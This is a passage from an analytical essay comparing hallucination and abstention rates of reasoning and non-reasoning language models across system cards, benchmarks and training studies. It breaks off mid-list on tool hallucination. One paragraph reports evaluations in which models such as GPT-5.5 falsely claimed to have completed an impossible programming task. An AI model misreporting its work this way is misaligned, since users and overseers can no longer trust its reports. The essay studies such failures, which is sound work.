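GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, reversed the trend again. Its system card reports the share of factual claims that contained an error when the models answered prompts from real ChatGPT use with web browsing switched on. The reasoning version made errors in 4.5% of its claims, against 12.7% for o3. The version that answers without long reasoning improved less, with an error rate of 9.6%, against 12.9% for GPT-4o, according to CCStartup's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025). On these prompts the reasoning version had roughly half the error rate of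 the faster one, the opposite of what we would expect if reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks simply increased factual errors.

Web browsing complicates the comparison because a model that uses search better can make fewer errors without knowing more facts or abstaining more often. Testing models on SimpleQA without search avoids this problem, and OpenAI's summary of work by Kalai and colleagues compares two small reasoning models this way.

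| SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

These models got nearly the same number of questions right, but o4-mini made almost three times as many errors. (The figures for o4-mini differ slightly from those in its system card.) Judged on accuracy alone, o4-mini would seem the better model. Both models reason before answering, so reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to a high error rate. It is unclear from this comparison why the newer model was more cautious. OpenAI may have rewarded abstention directly. In that case, ordinary RLVR could still encourage guessing, but the later training would have outweighed that effect.

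According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*, OpenAI's error rates rose with GPT-5.1 Thinking and then fell with GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI found incorrect claims in 1.1% of cases for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error went from 7.3% to 8.8% and then to 5.8%. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the first rate fell by about 27% and the second by about 21%, both less than the 40% in the headline.

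The error rates in a system card are useful for little more than comparing the models in that card. GPT-5 Thinking, for example, has an error rate of 4.5% in its own card but 1.1% in the comparison with GPT-5.2, presumably because OpenAI changed the prompts or the grading.

OpenAI also claims that GPT-5.5 Instant, one of its faster models, produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*. The company reported a 37.3% reduction in inaccurate claims on conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Part of that reduction could come from how the conversations were selected, because an earlier model had already made mistakes in them.

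Newer models were not steadily more accurate about their own work either. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave models an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of attempts, up from 7% for GPT-5.4, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, apparently did better. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it falsely claimed to have completed work at a sharply lower rate than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

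Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows that a strong model can answer many factual questions correctly and still abstain often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports how it did on a test in 12 languages based on Wikipedia articles that originally existed in only one language. Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly, the lowest share of any model compared, and answered "Unsure" to 55.2%. If the rest of its answers were correct, it was right on about 73% of the questions it attempted. On SimpleQA Verified, it answered 70.2% of the questions correctly.

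Published error rates therefore don't rise steadily with each generation of reasoning models. They also can't show how errors vary with the amount of reasoning training, because the companies don't publish comparable figures for that training. GPT-5 might have had more reinforcement learning than o3 on mathematics, on abstention, or on both.

### Independent results on hard factual questions

The company Artificial Analysis has scored several generations of models the same way on the AA-Omniscience test. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, so the other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

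The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among questions a model didn't answer correctly, so it can rise even as models make fewer errors. In Artificial Analysis's spring 2026 standings, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting had 57% accuracy and a net score of 20, so it must have got about 37% of the questions wrong. It made about a quarter fewer errors than GPT-5, but its hallucination rate was higher, at about 86% compared with 81%.

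The next table shows the results of the same arithmetic for other leading models. The first four rows use the original questions, and the last two use version 1.1, from which Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. "Neither" covers abstentions and partly right answers. The figures are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
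|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, version 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, version 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

GPT-6 Astra made far fewer errors than GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 44 on the original questions at its high reasoning setting. Claude models had the three highest accuracies, at 67%, 66% and 65%, so Astra's accuracy was at most 65% and it got at most about 21% of the questions wrong. From GPT-5 to Astra, the share of questions that OpenAI's leading models got wrong fell by more than half in about a year.

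Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro, with nearly the same accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro got 56% of the original questions right, but its net score was at most 20, so it must have got at least 36% wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 22% wrong. Most of the improvement came from replacing wrong answers with abstentions or partial answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, published by Artificial Analysis in October 2026, reported a hallucination rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model, so it answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly.

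Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 on version 1.1, second to Gemini 4 Carbon's 54. Its accuracy at this setting was at most 66%, so it got at most about 18% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but made more than four times as many errors. The developers of both models build reasoning models, and the difference seems to reflect how readily each model answers when unsure.

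A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful. Before the revision, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It has about a billion weights and was run without reasoning. A model that small can't know many expert facts, so it must have abstained on nearly every question it didn't get right.

Because the prompt for AA-Omniscience encourages abstention, these results also depend on how well a model follows that instruction.

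### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer answers in three-turn conversations. The conversations start from 950 questions: 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. One legal question is whether a witness in an assault trial may testify that the defendant had planned to visit his mother in a distant city. Another language model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two replies.

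The model must cite a source for each factual claim. A judging system then takes up to five claims from each reply, searches for the sources and reads them in full, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist, if any detail of the citation is wrong, or if the source supports only part of the claim. A claim that counts as a hallucination can therefore still be true, such as a correct statement of law with the wrong year in its citation. In programming, the system marks a whole reply as a hallucination if it contains an invented package or function, or an invented option for a real function.

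To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three fields that require citations and all 200 in programming. The table gives the share of failures, averaged over the four fields.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
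| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 46.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 56.4% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% |

Reasoning lowered the average failure rate for both GPT models, though GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in medicine when it reasoned. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the average hardly changed, because small improvements in three fields offset a clear decline in programming. These comparisons mainly measure the effect of writing a reasoning trace before answering. DeepSeek's two versions are modes of the same model, so reinforcement learning could have changed both equally, and comparing them would not show that change.

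Failure rates did not fall steadily with more reasoning. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's failure rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. The number of different sources GPT-5.2 cited rose from 647 without reasoning to 920 at the high setting. The judge takes at most five claims from each reply, so a longer answer doesn't get a worse score merely for containing more claims, but someone reading the whole answer might still come across more unsupported ones.

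Web search helped much more than reasoning for some models. It cut the average failure rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. On research questions, search reduced GPT-5.2's rate of faulty citations from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the sources still didn't support 51.6% of the model's claims about them. When system cards test models with browsing, search can therefore remove many errors without changing what the model knows.

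Fan and colleagues also gave models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, such as the height of the nonexistent Mount Everbriar. Models tended to abstain on invented artworks and papers but guess about little-known real ones. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 abstained more often, especially on obscure facts, while DeepSeek-V3.2 abstained less often. Not all reasoning models habitually guess, then, even if outcome rewards encourage guessing in theory.

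When two human graders agreed on whether a source supported a claim, the judge gave the same verdict 87.9% of the time. The graders agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. A difference of one percentage point, such as the one between DeepSeek's two averages, is therefore too small to interpret.

### Tests that supply the facts

Vectara, a company that sells tools for searching documents and answering questions from them, asks models to summarize a document and counts how often the summary contains a claim that the document doesn't support. The model needs no stored facts for this task, and abstaining is rarely sensible, so the results can't show whether errors on factual questions come from lost knowledge or from guessing.

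The ranking is very different from one based on knowledge. The blog post *GPT-5.5 hallucination rate* lists Vectara's May 2026 rates as 3.1% for GPT-5.4-nano, 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 6.1% for DeepSeek-V3. The first two are small models built for speed and low cost. In HalluHard, however, the similarly small GPT-5-nano had the worst average, 85.1%. A small model can stick closely to a document it is given and still invent sources when it has to rely on memory.

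*HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against artificial worlds whose contents are known exactly. On the hardest grid-world tasks, o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate, 15.5%, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 17.8% with reasoning and 19.5% without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17.9% and 20.0%. So o3, which became notorious for false answers about people, did well when the facts could be worked out from a defined world. This fits the idea that o3's weakness was answering questions when it couldn't recall the facts, and it counts against the idea that reasoning training had made the model careless in general.

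### Why released models can't settle the cause

Successive models differ in more than their reasoning training, and companies rarely publish even the size of their leading models. When GPT-5.5 gets more questions right than GPT-5, reinforcement learning might still have destroyed some knowledge while better pretraining added more, and a total score would not show the loss.

Training that teaches models when to abstain is an even larger problem for this question. If developers noticed that RLVR made their models guess and then trained them to admit ignorance, the released models could have low error rates even though RLVR does increase factual errors. If a company instead trained a model to answer more often because users disliked refusals, errors could rise even though RLVR had no effect. Such choices could account for most of the differences between Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models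 on AA-Omniscience.

A company could learn much more from a matched comparison of its own checkpoints. OpenAI has not published one for o3 or any of the later models discussed here, and neither Anthropic nor Google has published one for theirs. DeepSeek-AI, however, has released the weights of both R1-Zero and the pretrained model it was made from.

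## Comparisons of open models with and without reasoning training

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model on a set of questions and record every reply. Developers often also release the model they started from, so researchers can compare a reasoning model with its parent. If the parent isn't available, they can use a sibling, another model built from the same pretrained one. The two models share their pretraining, so a difference between them should come from a later stage of training.

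R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it was trained from, would make an excellent pair to compare because they differ only in reinforcement learning. But Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, decided that V3-Base was so large that running it would take too much computing power. They instead compared the finished R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek-AI trained from the same base model for ordinary chat, and tested 11 other pairs.

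### Results for twelve pairs

Yao and colleagues grouped the reasoning models by how they were trained: a cold start followed by RLVR, reinforcement learning without a cold start, or distillation alone. They tested the models on SimpleQA and 17,944 TriviaQA questions, omitting TriviaQA's Wikipedia passages so that the models had to rely on parametric knowledge. Another language model graded the answers. The table gives accuracy for the comparison model, then for the reasoning model.

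| Recipe | Comparison model | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cold start and RL | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5% | 76.8 → 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 5.8 → 6.7% | 61.1 → 65.1% |
| | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5% | 48.2 → 50.6% |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0% | 68.1 → 70.8% |
| RL alone | MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8% | 45.4 → 15.5% |
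| | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9% | 54.5 → 34.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9% | 64.1 → 58.5% |
| Distillation alone | Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2% | 64.3 → 58.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4% | 64.1 → 63.0% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9% | 63.2 → 47.2% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9% | 74.1 → 75.2% |
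| | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2% | 60.6 → 62.3% |

All four models with a cold start and reinforcement learning did better than their partners on both tests. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons, and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost two thirds of its parent's score on TriviaQA. Each distilled model did worse on at least one test, and all five had a lower average across the two. (Differences of less than about a point on SimpleQA could easily be chance.)

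Yao and colleagues conclude that both training stages together generally reduce hallucination, and that either stage alone increases it. But they report only accuracy, so R1 could have scored higher than V3 by guessing at questions that V3 declined to answer. It could then also have given more false answers, as o3 did compared with o1.

The accuracy losses under reinforcement learning alone are harder to explain by guessing, because guessing should leave accuracy unchanged or raise it slightly. These models must have either lost facts or failed to produce facts they still had.

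In the table, reinforcement learning alone lowered Qwen2.5-32B's scores by 3.8 points on SimpleQA and 5.6 on TriviaQA, while distillation lowered them by 2.3 and 1.1. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to reduce factual recall more, but the training material also differed. The DAPO model was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, whereas DeepSeek-AI's 800,000 distillation examples also covered writing and factual questions, which may have helped preserve the model's recall.

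### Loops and mismatched answers

To find out why some models did worse, Yao and colleagues took wrong answers from one model for each recipe and had a language model check them for two faults. In *flaw repetition*, the reasoning trace keeps returning to the same faulty idea. When asked what a character in the television series *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero wrote variations on the same invented quotation over and over and never reached an answer. In a *think-answer mismatch*, the final answer contradicts the trace. One distilled model settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of a jazz band, the Red Hot Peppers, then answered "Fred Hager". (The paper lists Keppard as the correct answer, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

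Flaw repetition occurred in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on SimpleQA and 14.7% on TriviaQA. GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both training stages, had a rate below 6% on both tests. A distilled model's rate was 9.7% on SimpleQA and 17.9% on TriviaQA. Mismatches were rarer, at 4% to 5% for DeepMath-Zero and less than 2% for the other two models.

These faults can explain only part of DeepMath-Zero's 20-point drop in accuracy on TriviaQA. The model got 65.6% of the questions wrong, and at most 19% of those wrong answers had either fault, which is about 12 points of accuracy. Even if it would otherwise have answered all of these questions correctly, about 8 points of the drop remain unexplained. Also, a reply that loops until it reaches the length limit is useless, but it doesn't present a false answer to a user who sees only final answers.

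The researchers also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They asked each question ten times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. If seven of the ten replies agree, a well-calibrated model should be right on about 70% of such questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and 0.114 for its parent. It was also larger for the distilled Qwen3-14B than for its parent (0.183 versus 0.110), but smaller for GLM-4-Z1-32B (0.12 versus 0.146). Calibration worsened in the same groups as accuracy, though a larger gap could mean either too much confidence or too little.

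Yao and colleagues also tried to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly. They report that prediction became much less accurate after reinforcement learning alone or distillation alone, but their figures look like a mistake. Nine of the ten prediction accuracies match the same models' accuracies on TriviaQA to the decimal. One of them is 15.5%, for a model that got 84.5% of the questions wrong, so predicting "wrong" every time would have been 84.5% accurate.

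The total change in a model's weights doesn't predict whether it makes more factual errors after training, contrary to what a simple theory of forgetting might suggest. The study found that the average weight changed about 290 times as much in GLM-4-Z1-32B as in DeepMath-Zero, yet GLM improved and DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA. This doesn't rule out forgetting, because a small change could still affect weights that matter for recall.

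### Opposite results for DeepSeek-R1

Li and Ng began the paper presenting their theory of noisy updates by comparing 12 models in six pairs. R1 did worse than V3 in all their tests, the opposite of what Yao and colleagues found for the same two models.

Li and Ng used three sets of questions. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and HalluQA has 450 questions in Chinese. For both, another language model judged whether each answer was truthful. HaluEval-QA has 10,000 questions with two candidate answers each, and the model must pick the correct one. They show the results for the six pairs in a chart without exact figures, but a later table gives scores for both models in three of the pairs. Higher scores are better.

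| Ordinary model and reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2% | 70.6 → 51.8% | 59.1 → 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9% | 38.4 → 11.6% | 32.0 → 3.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8% | 36.7 → 14.6% | 12.2 → 4.6% |

The choice of tests may explain the disagreement about R1. SimpleQA and TriviaQA mainly test whether a model can recall a fact, TruthfulQA tests whether it rejects a popular falsehood, and HaluEval-QA tests whether it can tell a correct answer from an invented one. R1 could be better than V3 at recall and worse at the other two.

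The HaluEval-QA scores also raise a doubt about how Li and Ng counted errors. Choosing at random between two answers would give a score of about 50%, but the distilled models scored 11.6% and 14.6%, and even the two ordinary models beside them scored below 40%. Many replies probably stopped early or didn't give the choice in the required format and were counted as wrong, since a lack of knowledge can't explain scores that low. If so, format problems could also explain part of R1's decline on this test.

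Li and Ng examined 200 of the HaluEval-QA questions that V3 answered correctly but R1 did not. They traced most of R1's failures to a wrong step in the reasoning. In the next most common type of failure, the reasoning was correct but the final answer was wrong, which is the mismatch that Yao and colleagues described. Li and Ng didn't examine questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so their sample can't show whether reasoning introduced more errors than it corrected.

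Li and Ng say in their abstract that reinforcement learning for reasoning significantly increases hallucinations, but four of their six reasoning models are distilled from R1 and had no reinforcement learning of their own. Some of the pairs are also poorly matched. DeepSeek-AI built R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, not from the general chat model it is compared with. Some of the difference could therefore have existed before distillation.

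In one comparison in the same table, however, the reasoning model did better. OpenAI's o1 scored 3 to 8 points higher than GPT-4o on all three tests. Both models are closed and may differ in many ways, but the result is further evidence that reasoning models don't always do worse on such tests.

### Questions without an answer

Neither of these studies counted abstentions, so neither could directly test whether reasoning models guess more. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they shouldn't answer directly. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Others rest on a false assumption, concern an unsolved problem or leave out information needed for a calculation. A model can abstain by saying that it doesn't know, asking for missing information or pointing out a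 false assumption.

Two reasoning models abstained much less often than the models they came from. R1-Distill-Llama-70B abstained on 46% of these questions, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5-32B. Both reasoning models were more accurate on questions that did have answers. We would expect both changes if the models had become more willing to answer.

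The drop extended to mathematics and science, where the reasoning models had the most practice. When a problem lacked a necessary detail, they often made one up and used it to solve the problem. Their traces contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can recognize internally, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain openly. At least some of the wrong answers therefore come from models answering despite signs of uncertainty. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when given an instruction describing when to do so.

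The judge, a small Llama model, matched human labels on 88% of sampled replies. Those replies came from two models without reasoning training, so the judge's accuracy on reasoning models is less certain. Still, grading mistakes alone are unlikely to produce a difference of 20 points or more.

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist, which rules out the possibility that a model once knew the answer and forgot it. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real terms and names to make more than 60,000 invented ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They kept only combinations that didn't appear in a collection of over two trillion tokens of text. A reply counts as a hallucination if it gives information about the invented thing as though it were real.

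The next table shows the hallucination rates of selected models on smaller subsets of the benchmark. "Details" is the average for questions about what something means, when it originated or happened, and where.

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: details | Names: does it exist? | Names: details |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4% | 61% | 5% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 38% | 4% | 54% |
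| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9% | 56% | 15% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 8% | 4% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 43% | 17% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 81% | 48% | 83% |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, rarely treated an invented thing as real when asked directly whether it existed. But when a question assumed the thing existed, the model usually made up a meaning, date or place for it at the low reasoning setting. Accepting such assumptions was its main weakness, which resembles guessing more than forgetting.

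Jung and Gonen found higher rates in reasoning models than in most non-reasoning models, but Gemma 3, a non-reasoning model, had the highest rate. Model families differ so much that this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning training. GPT-OSS-20B has no counterpart without reasoning training, and Jung and Gonen didn't test Qwen2.5-32B, the parent of the distilled model.

More reasoning did not raise GPT-OSS-20B's hallucination rate, which fell on all four kinds of question when the reasoning setting went from low to medium. However, these figures cover only replies that reached a final answer, and at the medium and high settings the model tended to reach its output limit first. If this happened most often on questions where it would have hallucinated, the true improvement is smaller. Kirichenko and colleagues got a less favourable result when they varied s1.1's reasoning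 limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, the model's accuracy improved, but on unanswerable mathematics problems it abstained no more often in one test set and less often in another.

Questions about invented things are useful mainly if they predict how a model handles obscure facts. Across eight models, abstention rates for invented things correlated at 0.76 with those for rare real things, but only at 0.32 with those for common ones. The eight models did not include GPT-OSS-20B or the distilled DeepSeek model. Of 64 replies that abstained, 11 still contained other false information, usually about a related topic.

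### Which stage made the difference

For a model with a cold start, the effect of reinforcement learning is the difference between the checkpoints at the end of the cold start and at the end of reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues didn't test any such pair. Their two versions of Qwen3-32B are the same weights with reasoning switched on or off, so both had the same reinforcement learning. R1 and V3 share a base but were trained differently after it, and R1's training included supervised examples of factual question answering. GLM-4-Z1-9B is also compared with a chat model, because its developer didn't release its parent. GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared with its parent, but the difference includes the effects of every later training stage. The improvement in this group therefore can't be attributed to reinforcement learning.

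For the same reason, a decline after distillation can't be attributed to reinforcement learning. Distillation could itself cause errors, because the small model is trained to copy one that has learned more facts. Suppose R1 correctly recalls an obscure date in one of its traces. A small model that never learned this date in pretraining is still trained to reproduce the sentence, and it may learn to state dates confidently even when it hasn't learned them. Both of the reasoning models that abstained much less in AbstentionBench were trained by imitation, so their results have the same limitation.

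Accuracy mostly fell in the three pairs with reinforcement learning alone, which come closest to a fair test. But these pairs start from pretrained models that haven't learned to answer questions in a conversation, so Yao and colleagues showed each pretrained model three examples and put the same examples in the question for models that use a chat format. A model trained mainly on mathematics might handle these prompts badly without having lost any facts. The three projects also used different data, rewards and training settings, so we can't tell from the table why one model lost 30 points on TriviaQA and another lost 6. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they only analysed released models and call for studies with stricter controls.

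Kirichenko and colleagues could separate the effect of RLVR from that of earlier training stages because Lambert and colleagues had released a checkpoint of *Tülu 3* after every stage. The table shows how often each checkpoint abstained on questions it shouldn't answer directly, and how accurately it answered the questions it should.

| Checkpoint | 8B: abstained | 8B: accuracy | 70B: abstained | 70B: accuracy |
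|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretrained model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After SFT | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After preference training | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

RLVR reduced abstention by two points in the smaller model and one point in the larger, compared with an average of 24 points for the two models trained by imitation. Kirichenko and colleagues describe this as a surprising degradation and suggest that a clear-cut reward for correct answers unduly influences how models handle uncertain questions. The direction of the changes fits that explanation, but changes this small might disappear with a different judge or another sample of replies.

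These results also don't show the most that reinforcement learning could affect factual errors. Lambert and colleagues weren't trying to produce long reasoning traces like R1's, and a longer run on harder problems could have a larger effect.

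## Experiments that train on mathematics and measure errors elsewhere

Researchers can train a model only on mathematics and test it on other tasks before and after. With a released model, they have to accept the training its developer chose.

Three experiments trained models on mathematics and tested them for errors elsewhere. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, counted how often models declined questions that have no answer. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, gave models requests that required a tool they didn't have. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured accuracy and confidence on other sets of questions, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

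| Experiment | Starting models | Mathematics training | Compared with | Test outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights | 200 steps on 40,007 competition problems | The same models before training | Factual questions with no answer |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K word problems, with regular checkpoints | Earlier checkpoints | Requests that need a missing tool |
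| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 15,000 problems | The same model before training | Accuracy and confidence on five question sets |

The main results are single figures rather than ranges over several random seeds, so small changes could be chance.

### Mathematics problems without an answer

Shi and colleagues started from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems, and used OpenAI's o3-mini to make some of them impossible to solve by deleting a necessary fact, making a fact vague, adding an unrealistic condition, asking about something not mentioned in the problem, or cutting the question itself. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, and the solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version omits the starting number, so many answers are possible. After ordinary reinforcement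 learning, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

It can be hard to tell whether an altered olympiad problem is really unsolvable. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged that 87% of o3-mini's alterations had worked, but their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The test included 246 altered problems that people had verified. It also included 600 unsolvable word problems from the existing UMWP dataset and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from the existing SelfAware dataset, such as where all aliens are located.

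The training used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which compares each answer's reward with a second network's prediction instead of with the average reward for a group of answers. Every question came with an instruction for the model to write "I don't know" in the answer box if it didn't know the answer. After ordinary training, all four models declined to answer less often on all three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards.

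Shi and colleagues describe reductions of more than 80% in refusal rates. These must be relative reductions, because before training the models declined at most about 20% of the unanswerable questions on average, so the rate could not fall by more than about 20 percentage points. The size of the drop for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is unclear, because the paper's results table lists refusal rates of 0% to 1% after ordinary training, but the description of its learning curves gives an average of 20% to 25%.

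The scoring may also exaggerate the problem. A reply counts as a refusal only if the box contains "I don't know", so "not enough information" would count as a hallucination. Training on thousands of problems with numerical answers could change what a model puts in the box without making it equally overconfident in ordinary conversation.

Still, the change is in the direction the theory predicts. The instruction invited models to abstain, but they earned no reward for it. Shi and colleagues didn't report how often the models abstained during training, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from directly discouraging abstention and how much from a general habit of answering. Without the instruction, the direct effect would probably be smaller.

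### Rewarding "I don't know"

In further runs, Shi and colleagues replaced some of the training problems with versions altered to be unanswerable, and rewarded the model for responding "I don't know" to those. The table compares ordinary training with training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable. The last column is the average over five sets of solvable mathematics problems.

| Model | Declined UMWP | Declined SelfAware | Declined altered problems | Accuracy on solvable problems |
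|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81% | 1 → 94% | 1 → 73% | 53 → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85% | 9 → 99% | 2 → 90% | 53 → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79% | 1 → 70% | 0 → 75% | 34 → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4% | 16 → 35% | 0 → 1% | 49 → 47% |

This comparison is well matched because the only intended difference is the 10% of problems and their reward. It shows that reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't inevitably stop a model from abstaining. The smallest model needed more unanswerable examples, and declined about 90% of the unanswerable questions when they made up 30% of its training. Larger shares could reduce accuracy on solvable mathematics, which fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B when half the training problems were unanswerable.

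To see what the new reward teaches, let *s* be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and *p* the model's chance of solving it if it does have an answer. "I don't know" earns *s* on average and an attempt earns (1 − *s*)*p*, so abstaining pays only when

*s* > (1 − *s*)*p*

Ordinary training includes no altered problems (*s* = 0), so abstaining never increases the expected reward. If 10% of the problems are altered and a model can't tell which, abstaining increases its expected reward only when its chance of success is below about 11%. Three of the models declined most of the altered problems and lost little accuracy on the others, so they must have learned to recognise many of the altered ones.

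But the reward for "I don't know" on a solvable problem is zero, however unlikely the model is to solve it. The training therefore teaches the model to judge whether a question has an answer, not whether the model knows it. A model could become very good at refusing unanswerable questions about aliens and still invent an obscure politician's birthplace, because the question about the birthplace has an answer.

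The results on SelfAware show that refusal habits carried over from mathematics to factual questions. Ordinary training made the models decline fewer of these questions, and adding unanswerable mathematics made them decline many more. However, Shi and colleagues didn't test factual questions that have answers, so a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 100% on their version of SelfAware. Their experiment supports the guessing explanation, but it doesn't measure false answers to ordinary factual questions and can't detect lost knowledge.

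### Requests for tools that don't exist

Yin and colleagues tested a different kind of invention. Many language models can call tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, by writing the tool's name and the necessary inputs in a fixed format. Other software then runs the tool and returns the result. The researchers used ChatGPT-4o to write requests for 296 tools and tested each model in two conditions:

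- **No tool:** The user asks for a particular tool, but the model has none.
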